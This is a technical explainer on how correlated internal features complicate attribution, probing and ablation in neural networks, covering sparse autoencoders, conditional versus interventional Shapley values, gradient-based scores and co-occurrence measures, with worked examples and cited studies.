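# Handling correlated features in the attribution, probing and ablation of neural networks

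## What correlated internal features are and why they cause trouble

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, the input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activations at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to find out which of these internal quantities a given output depends on. Correlated features are quantities that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and they make this task harder. If two features are always active at the same time, researchers cannot tell which one affected the output just by watching the network run.

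"Feature" here means any quantity inside the network that an analyst treats as one unit: a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a learned unit of the kind described below. A concept is a property of the input that a person can label, such as past tense or positive sentiment. A feature may encode one concept, part of one, or several. Single neurons often respond to several concepts because networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that this undermines causal tests, because an intervention on such a neuron affects every concept it encodes.

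The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common remedy. It is a second, smaller model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, an activation vector a becomes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), and then â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ sets negative values (in some designs, all but the few largest values) to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, the matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Training pushes the reconstruction â towards a while keeping most entries of f at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. One latent in the largest dictionary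 fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. That is a tiny fraction of the whole, but it can still leave a couple of hundred candidates active at once when someone asks why the model produced its next word.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from activations. For example, a probe on a middle layer might predict whether a chat model is about to refuse a request. Attribution scores each feature's contribution to one output, so a feature for France might score +0.8 towards "Paris" as the next word. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and observe what changes, such as whether the model refuses more often.

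Ablation replaces a feature's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measures the change in output. In an experiment from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), zeroing nine selected latents cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing random sets of nine other latents with similar frequency and strength of activation left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Without this comparison, the drop to 18.4% would be hard to interpret, because zeroing any nine similarly active latents might lower accuracy.

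These tools yield different kinds of evidence, and the difference matters most when features are correlated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the tools by computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". On this ladder, a successful probe establishes an association, while ablation and steering establish the effect of an intervention, which is a higher rung. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

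### Five ways that features become correlated

Two features are correlated when the activation of one carries information about the activation of the other. If two on-or-off features were independent, and one were on in a share p of inputs and the other in a share q, both would be on together in a share p·q. They are positively correlated if they are on together more often than that, and negatively correlated if less often. Negative correlation is easy to overlook, though *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes it as prevalent throughout language. Correlation also depends on the inputs and on the span of text over which it is measured, since two latents may never be active on the same token but still be active in all the same documents.

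A correlation does not reveal where it came from, and the origin decides whether an analyst should treat the pair as one unit.

**One concept can be split over several latents.** Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a San Francisco latent in a dictionary of one million that became two latents in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. It also examines five latents in one SAE layer that all broadly refer to coffee. Concepts that vary continuously are also spread over several latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or surfaces in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that fire together, or with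 latents that each respond to one part of it and so tend not to fire together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found a mixture of the two.

Treating the pieces of a concept as one unit is right when the question concerns the whole concept and the pieces push the output the same way, but not when the question depends on a finer distinction, such as Wednesday versus Thursday. The pieces may also rarely fire together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One fired 316 times, on definite articles, and the other 57 times, on possessives, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet when Zhang and Wang injected the two decoder directions at the same positions with equal strength, both raised the score of the same target word, by 0.556 and 0.611 on average. A search for latents that fire together would have missed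 this pair. This is one example, but in the paper's wider sample, 21.5% of the pairs with closely aligned decoder directions fired at largely separate positions.

Several components can do the same job, so the model can still produce the right output when one is removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Attention heads (components that move information between tokens) called name movers copy "Anna" to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, do not normally copy the name but start to when the regular name movers are disabled. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

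Latents seem to show something similar. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ablated fifteen name-selective latents at once in the same model, and the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. Backup is only one possible explanation, because the fifteen latents accounted for just 31% of the variance in the activations, and much of the information may have been elsewhere. Treating true duplicates as one unit is right when the question is how much the output depends on the function they share, because scoring them separately can lead to the conclusion that none of them matters.

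**A general and a specific concept.** A text about a dog is a text about an animal, so a dog feature should be on only when an animal feature is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build this rule into their synthetic data by setting the specific feature to zero whenever its parent is off. They can also make siblings such as dog and bird exclude each other, which gives negative correlation between two features that both correlate positively with animal. Merging parent and child is usually wrong, because the animal feature can matter in a sentence about a bird while the dog feature is off. Natural data contain such sentences, which can help an analyst tell the two features apart. However, SAE training can blur them through absorption, in which the general latent stops firing on some of the specific cases.

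Latents for unrelated things can fire together because writers put those things in the same text. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counted two latents as co-occurring when both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and found that latents firing mainly on mathematics and code documents also had similar directions. A latent for closing brackets and a latent for variable names may both be in that group but do different things. Merging them into one unit would give a reasonable indicator that the text is code, but it would not explain well why the model closed a bracket. In an extreme case described by Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together in the data, and even a method mathematically guaranteed to recover what varies will not recover the two separately.

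**One feature computed from another.** Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, so a downstream feature may rise and fall with an upstream one because the network derives it from that one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by graded amounts and measured 81 downstream directions. Sixty-eight responded reliably and roughly in proportion: 16 were relays that passed the signal on, and 52 were counterweights that pushed against it. (They chose directions tied to the vocabulary of truth and falsity, so the ratio need not hold elsewhere.)

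A neuron that counteracts another should be analyzed separately from it, because adding their effects together hides both. The choice is less clear when one neuron passes on another's signal. A rough summary can treat the chain as one path, but merging the neurons hides their order, because changing the upstream neuron affects the downstream one and not the reverse.

### A three-feature example

A small artificial case holds the difficulty in a form that anyone can check by hand. Let A1, A2 and B be features that are either on (1) or off (0). In half of natural inputs all three are on, and in the rest all three are off. The output is

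F = 2·max(A1, A2) − 1.5·B.

The term max(A1, A2) equals 1 when either A feature is on, so turning on the second adds nothing if the first is already on. F is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when all the features are on and 0 when they are all off.

A1 and A2 do one job and B opposes it. GPT-2 small has a loosely similar arrangement. Besides the name movers and their backups, *Interpretability in the Wild* found negative name movers, heads that write in the opposite direction and lower the model's confidence in the name, perhaps to avoid a high loss when the model is wrong. One difference is that A2 is always active, whereas a backup head normally doesn't do the job.

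None of this structure is visible in natural data. Every pair of features has a correlation of exactly 1, and each feature has a correlation of exactly 1 with F. B lowers F by 1.5 whenever it is on, and still its presence predicts a higher F as reliably as that of A1. Many different rules fit everything the analyst has seen:

| Rule for F | All off | All on | Only A1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(A1, A2) − 1.5·B (the true rule) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
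| 0.5·A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5·B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (A1 + A2 + B) / 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The rules differ only in the last column, a state that never occurs unless someone intervenes to create it. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Adding more natural inputs would not shrink this class, because they would repeat the same two of the eight states that three on-off features can take.

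Correlations in real networks are rarely perfect, so a large enough sample will usually contain some inputs on which one feature appears without the others. Those inputs are few and may be unusual in other ways, so estimates based on them are unreliable.

### Two opposite errors

An analyst who reports A1 and A2 as two mechanisms splits one mechanism into several. Depending on the method, each feature then gets part of the credit for one job, or each looks dispensable because the other compensates when it is removed. If the analyst instead notices the perfect correlation and treats all three features as one group, they merge several mechanisms into one. The group's net effect is +0.5, so it appears to support F weakly, although it combines contributions of +2 and −1.5.

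A stricter threshold for grouping features reduces wrong merges but tends to cause more wrong splits, and a looser one does the reverse. In the example, no correlation threshold works, because the pair that belongs together has the same correlation as the pairs that don't.

Zhang and Wang state the same two errors as requirements that each unit in a dictionary stand for one concept and each concept have one unit. In their tests of more than 600 SAEs, the latents that account for the largest share of activation violated each requirement somewhat more often than the rest. Given a written description of one of these latents, a language model ranked three sample texts correctly by activation 61.8% of the time, slightly less than the 64.1% for other latents. The difference in near-duplicates was larger, as these latents had a median of 1.64 times the average number of closely aligned partners.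 Zhang and Wang add that a dictionary could meet both requirements and still mislead about causes, which depend on how later layers use each latent.

### The order of work

Munigety proposes a general sequence for feature analysis: write down the hypothesis and what would count against it, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, and repeat the tests on changed prompts before relying on the result. Correlated features require extra steps in the middle of this sequence.

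The analyst starts by deciding what an attribution score should mean, because methods divide shared credit differently (Shapley values, for instance, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added). The analyst then measures which features depend on one another and checks whether the dictionary has already mixed correlated concepts, in which case no later step can rely on its latents as they stand. Grouping or pruning features makes sense only after these checks, and any group is still a hypothesis. Probes take little compute and give evidence about what the features encode, while ablations of single features and whole groups show which ones the output depends on. The analyst then looks inside each group for members that do different jobs, and compares the group with random sets of features matched for size, layer and activity. The order can change.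 Munigety swapped values into GPT-2 small's layers before extracting any latents, because that experiment showed where in the network to look for them.

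## Choosing what an attribution score should mean

When features are independent, the expected output changes by the same amount whether we observe that a feature is on or switch it on ourselves. Correlation can make these amounts differ. In the three-feature example, B predicts a higher F, but switching B on lowers F, and an attribution score can represent only one of these facts.

What an attribution score should mean depends on how the analyst will use it. An analyst who uses a latent as a warning sign that a chat model is about to refuse only needs to know how the latent's activity predicts the output. To stop the refusal by ablating or steering the latent, the analyst needs to know how changing it affects the output.

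### The Shapley value and what "absent" means

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. In attribution the features are the players and the output is the payout. For a set N of n features, the score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The bracket on the right is what j adds when it joins S. The weight is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

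*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The scores add up to the whole amount to be divided, two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every subset, a feature gets a score of zero if it adds nothing to any subset, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The exact calculation uses all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, and Aas and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten features. With a couple of hundred active latents, an analyst has to approximate, usually by sampling subsets.

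The formula doesn't specify v(S). A network cannot run with a feature missing, so some value has to stand in for every absent one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices, here for an input x:

- The conditional value is v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]. It averages F over the natural inputs that match x on every feature in S.
- The interventional value, also called marginal, is v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]. It holds the features in S at their values in x and draws the rest from natural inputs, whether or not those inputs match x on S.
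- The single-reference value fills in the absent features from one fixed input, such as all zeros.

Conditional and interventional values coincide when the features are independent. With correlated features they generally differ, because the conditional average lets the features in S carry information about the absent ones, and the interventional average cuts that link. (The absent features stay correlated with each other in both.)

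### The three-feature example worked both ways

The input being explained has A1, A2 and B all on, so F = 0.5. The background consists of natural inputs, half with all three on and half with all three off, so its average F is 0.25. The scores must therefore add up to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Features present | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
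| A2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| A1 and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the conditional column, learning that any one feature is on tells us that all of them are, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.25 and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores 0.25/3 = 1/12.

For the interventional column, consider A1 alone. Half the time the background supplies A2 and B switched on, which gives F = 0.5, and half the time it supplies them switched off, which gives F = 2. The average is 1.25. For B alone the two cases give 0.5 and −1.5, with an average of −0.5. Putting the column into the Shapley formula gives

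φ_A1 = (1/3)(1.25 − 0.25) + (1/6)(1.25 − 1.25) + (1/6)(0.5 + 0.5) + (1/3)(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5.

A2 gets the same score by symmetry. B lowers the value by 0.75 whichever features are already present, so it scores −0.75.

| Score | A1 | A2 | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| Interventional, natural background | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Single reference, all off | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

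The conditional scores don't show that B opposes the A features, but the interventional scores do. Both sets add up to 0.25, so an analyst cannot tell from the total which kind a piece of software has produced. The last row has the same pattern at twice the size, because comparing the input with an all-off input leaves 0.5 to divide among the features.

Interventional Shapley values still don't show whether the two A features add up or substitute for each other. The rule A1 + A2 − 1.5·B, in which they add up, would produce exactly the same scores as F. The 0.5 for A1 also doesn't predict the effect of ablating it. Switching off A1 alone on this input leaves F unchanged because A2 is still on, whereas the score averages over cases with A2 on and cases with A2 off.

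### The dispute over conditional and interventional values

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used method and software package for Shapley scores. They defined the scores with conditional values, but approximated those with interventional ones because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from this.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional Shapley values, which had been treated as an approximation to conditional ones, are the right definition. Their main example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2, on data where x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give each feature 1/4, so the ignored feature gets half the credit. Interventional values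 give 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2.

A feature that adds nothing should score zero, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under conditional values, x2 adds something to v because knowing x2 reveals x1, so x2 can have a nonzero score even though f ignores it. Most people who ask which features a model relies on care about f.

They argue for the interventional value by treating the model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution, and the expected output then equals the interventional value. An analyst does not need to know why the inputs are correlated in the world, because the only causal relation involved is the one from the inputs to the output, which is known.

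Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to be the best guess at the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. By that standard, treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. Their own estimators come closer to the conditional Shapley values in their tests. Because the tests measure error against those values, they cannot show that conditional values are the right target.

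Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with interventional values and shows how the credit leaks. Let f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The conditional score of x1 is

φ_1 = β1·x1 + (r/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2).

If the model doesn't use x1 (β1 = 0), x1's score is still (r/2)·β2·x1. Rozenfeld also shows that, for two features, the conditional score is the average of two causal analyses, one assuming that x1 causes x2 and the other the reverse, though the data may support neither assumption.

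The main objection to interventional values is that they rely on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Drawing one feature independently of the other produces licensed drivers under 16. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. The three-feature example is an extreme case, because the interventional column uses all six of the states that natural inputs never produce.

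Rozenfeld replies that this is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and that analysts can often fix it at least in part. Supporters of conditional values, including Christopher Frye and colleagues in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), prefer to stay on the data manifold, the region that real inputs occupy. Sarpong and Commey point out that conditional values do stay within that region but require estimating averages in many dimensions. In the three-feature example, this restriction leaves only the all-on and all-off states, so every feature gets 1/12 again. The unnatural states it removes contain all the evidence that B does a different job.

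Rozenfeld summarises a compromise from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which is to use interventional values to explain a model and conditional values to study relationships in the data. This seems right for features inside a network, but interventional values are less informative for some claims than for others. An analyst who plans to ablate or steer will put the network into unnatural states anyway, and so needs to know how it behaves there. If the claim is about how the network handles ordinary text, a response that appears only under strange combinations of activations is weaker evidence.

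Attribution is also complicated when one internal feature is computed from another. Suppose U feeds D, the two always match, each is on half the time, and the output depends directly only on D. When both are on, interventional values give U nothing and D 0.5, because holding D at its background value blocks U's effect on the output. Conditional values give each 0.25. Causal versions of the Shapley value, which take the direction of influence as an input, can give all 0.5 to U. Rozenfeld notes that these versions capture indirect effects but violate the rule that features with equal contributions score the same. The problem does not arise among features in the same layer, since none of them feeds another.

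### Gradients as a cheap intervention score

An exact interventional calculation over hundreds of latents would take far too many runs of the network. Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass gives them for every feature at once. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. Multiplying the gradient by a planned change in the feature predicts the effect on the output.

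When the planned change runs from a baseline value x′_j to the actual value x_j, the result is usually called gradient × input:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∂F/∂x_j.

This is accurate when F is close to a straight line between the two points. Integrated gradients handle curvature better by averaging the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα.

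These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), as Shapley values with a single reference do, but the two methods can give individual features different scores when F is curved.

In the three-feature example, the gradient for B is −1.5 everywhere, which is correct even though B's correlation with F suggests the opposite. At the all-on input, raising A1 slightly increases F at a rate of 2, but lowering it doesn't change F because A2 takes over. The function has a corner there and no single gradient, so a program has to pick a value by convention. Real networks are mostly smoother than this, but the example shows why redundant features are hard to score with gradients. The slope at the current activation may not predict the effect of removing the feature.

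### What observation alone cannot settle

Researchers commonly look for SAE latents whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then ablate or steer those latents. Guo, Li and Chen examine when the first step can justify the second in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), and conclude that in general it can't.

Let H be the activations at one layer, F(H) the output (in their experiments, the log-probability of the correct answer), and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention makes. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

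α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ],

which is the gradient's prediction of the effect, averaged over prompts. Their non-identification result says that records of activations and outputs do not determine α. The proof builds a second function that matches all the records and responds differently to the edit. Take a direction ζ at right angles to every difference between natural activations, pick one natural activation h₁, and add ζ·(H − h₁) to F. The added term is zero on every natural input, so every correlation, rank test, difference in averages and probe coefficient stays the same. Yet α shifts by ζ·ū, where ū is the average edit. If the average edit has any part outside the natural directions, scaling ζ can give α any value and either sign. The rival rules for F in the three-feature example are a small case of this, since they agree on every natural input and differ once someone switches on A1 alone.

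The result assumes that the network is an unknown function, but an analyst with the weights can compute the gradient. It also applies only to edits that move outside the natural directions. Guo and colleagues found that, for a typical selected latent, more than 99.9% of the length of the average steering edit lay outside the directions that their prompts spanned. The figure is so high largely because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points can span only ten directions. They note that a small observed span does not imply a small span over all text.

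#### The gap between a probe and an intervention

A linear probe can still offer a prediction. Guo and colleagues regress the output on a latent's score (the activation measured along the latent's decoder direction) and multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to that score. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

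The Stein residual is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the average local slope. The omitted-variable term arises because a latent's score moves together with other quantities on natural prompts, and an edit moves only the latent. The covariance appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together from prompt to prompt. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount and can be large for ablating a latent that rarely fires. Guo and colleagues give a small case in which each term accounts for the whole gap:

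| Natural activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
| Two coordinates, always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit–gradient covariance |

Correlation between features affects the middle row. The probe reads the first coordinate and attributes the second coordinate's effect to it, just as conditional Shapley values gave credit to the ignored input in Janzing and colleagues' example. The error is worse for B, where a probe implies that switching B on raises F by 0.5, but the intervention lowers F by 1.5. The difference of 2 is the contribution of the A features, which are always on when B is on in natural inputs.

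In real dictionaries this dependence seems to be strong. Guo and colleagues roughly estimated that 99% of the variation in a typical selected latent's score was predictable from the other directions that the active latents span.

#### Four models and 1,755 prompts

Guo and colleagues tested the gap on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. They drew prompts from eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and two-digit subtraction, and used 7,063 to choose latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They fitted each probe within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, so that it could not succeed just by telling one answer from another.

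They first chose latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method designed to allow for dependence between features. For those latents, the median intervention attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe coefficient. Allowing for dependence when ranking latents therefore did not make the probe's numbers usable as predictions of an effect. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish" in Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. (The researchers picked this example afterwards because it shows the contrast.)

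The researchers then steered by small amounts along the latents with the largest probe coefficients, testing 380 combinations of latent and task. The gradient was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was in every combination, and the coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient was almost guaranteed to do well here, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. The size of the probe's error is more informative, and it isn't just a result of picking extreme coefficients, since the researchers estimated them again on fresh prompts.

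Ablating single latents is a harder test because it removes the whole activation. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

Predictions of zero count as wrong and account for much of the probe's shortfall, so a rate below 50% does not necessarily mean that the probe is worse than a coin toss. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation applies to every token after the first. For about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change where the gradient predicted a real one, almost always because the latent never fires on the last token. In another 11% to 24% of cases across the four models, the two predictions had opposite signs. Where the signs agreed, the probe's prediction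 was typically 7.5 to 11 times as large as the gradient's. Probes that averaged over token positions avoided most of the near-zero predictions but still overstated the effects overall.

The gap therefore reflects both correlation between latents and correlation between token positions. Under zero-ablation, the largest part of the gap for GPT-2 and the Gemma models came from the omitted-variable term at tokens the probe did not read. For Llama-3.1-8B, it came from the same term at the last token, where other directions in the same activation vector are the more likely cause.

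Gradients, too, are accurate only over a limited range. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the FDFI-selected latents. At five times that amount, the error in the gradient's prediction was more than half the size of the prediction for most of these latents.

The choice of score also affects which latents an analyst selects. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient, for every model and task. Compared with sets chosen by FDFI, the gradient-chosen sets had larger effects on average in three of the four models and smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues still recommend observational scores for finding candidates. A sensible procedure is to shortlist latents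 by correlation, rank them by gradient, and ablate the ones that matter to measure their effect.

### SHAP applied to SAE latents

An interventional score describes the function it was computed for, which may not be the network. This distinction matters for a test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026). The test used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 7, and single-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes on the latents to predict the label, one linear and the other a small neural network that reads 116 of the latents. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to explain each probe's output.

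Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 itself, ablating or steering individual latents, and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They were testing whether attribution scores that explained a probe's output for the review also predicted GPT-2's choice of word.

The size of the SHAP scores only weakly predicted the size of the steering effects. Across the 116 latents, the rank correlation was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, and both remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects for either probe. In random samples of 20 latents, no correlation remained significant after correction. For the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with one another much more closely than SHAP agreed with the steering effects, with rank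 correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies what drives the model.

Averaging, rather than SHAP itself, may explain why the scores failed to predict direction. For a linear probe, a latent's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and the background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains depends largely on sampling error. Two of their other results fit this explanation. The raw probe weights predicted direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averaged scores, even when the comparison included only active latents (0.14 against −0.31 for the linear probe).

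The success of the raw weights seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which probe coefficients performed poorly. One possible reason is that Xie and Al-Moubayed fitted all the latents in a single regression, which can partly separate correlated latents, whereas Guo and colleagues fitted one latent at a time. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in task, edits and measure of success.

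Xie and Al-Moubayed also built 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the one sentiment word from a review. They tested whether SHAP ranked the latents changed by the edit above randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, even though the deletions moved the model's preference between the two words in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. They suggest that deleting a word changes many latents, each too little to stand out. If so, scores for single latents would miss the effect, and an analyst would have to know which latents change together to find it.

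## Measuring which features depend on one another

An analyst can find latents that change together by running the network on a sample of text, recording the activations and computing a score for each pair of latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this and concluded that analysts cannot assume that SAE latents are independent, especially in small SAEs. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same pairs very differently.

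Scores based on firing cannot distinguish the pairs in the three-feature example, because all three features always fire together. Real latents fire together less consistently, but each is inactive on almost every token, which affects some scores much more than others.

### Pearson correlation, Jaccard overlap and mutual information

Pearson correlation compares how far two latents x and y are from their averages on each token t:

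r = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)² ).

Jaccard overlap ignores the strength of activation. If x fires on n_x tokens, y on n_y and both on n_xy, then

J = n_xy / (n_x + n_y − n_xy).

This is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing, p_xy, with the rate that independent latents would have:

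PMI = log₂[ p_xy / (p_x · p_y) ].

Dividing PMI by −log₂ p_xy gives normalised PMI, which is −1 for latents that never fire together, 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only fire together. The table shows the results of these formulas for pairs of on-off latents in a sample of 10,000 tokens.

| Pair | x fires | y fires | Both fire | Pearson | Jaccard | PMI | Normalised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
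| Half of firings shared | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| x fires only when y does | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Never together | 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −∞ | −1 |
| Frequent and independent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Very rare, one shared token | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 11.3 | 0.85 |

Pearson correlation barely detects the pair that never fires together. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, their correlation cannot fall below about −0.01, which is no larger in magnitude than the random error in a sample of this size. A search for correlations below −0.3, say, will never find a pair of rare latents.

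Pearson correlation is also sensitive to single tokens. Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens and share one token, as chance predicts. If every activation has strength 1, their correlation is 0. If both instead reach strength 20 on the shared token, it rises to 0.80. Both latents have mean activations close to zero, so tokens on which both are off add almost nothing to the covariance, and one strong token can outweigh the rest.

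Jaccard overlap avoids this problem but does not correct for chance. Two independent latents that each fire on half of all tokens score 0.33, the same as two rare latents that share half their firings. The score is also low when a specific latent fires only alongside a general one, because the general latent's other firings enlarge the denominator. It helps here to compute the overlap as a share of each latent's firings separately. For example, all of the specific latent's firings might coincide with the general one, but only 10% of the general latent's firings with the specific one. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) uses such shares to link latents in neighbouring layers.

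PMI corrects for chance, but it favours rare pairs. In the table, the highest PMI is for two latents that share only one token. This bias helps when the aim is to find unusual patterns. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid ten generated texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. Normalised PMI recovered the planted pairs once they filtered out latents with similar labels. A language model asked to look for correlations found them only in some orderings of the texts.

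Jaccard overlap and PMI both ignore how strongly latents activate, which can matter even when two latents fire on the same tokens. Clarke and colleagues describe latents for "some of" and "all of" that are both active on phrases with intermediate meanings. As the phrase moves from "many of" to "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. Jaccard overlap and PMI count these phrases only as joint firings, so they don't capture the shift.

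### Cosine similarity of decoder directions

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions d_i and d_j is

cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i · d_j / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖).

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions measures whether the latents add similar things to the reconstructed activation. It is 0.8 for the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for directions at right angles. It can be computed from the SAE's weights without running any text, but it doesn't measure when either latent fires.

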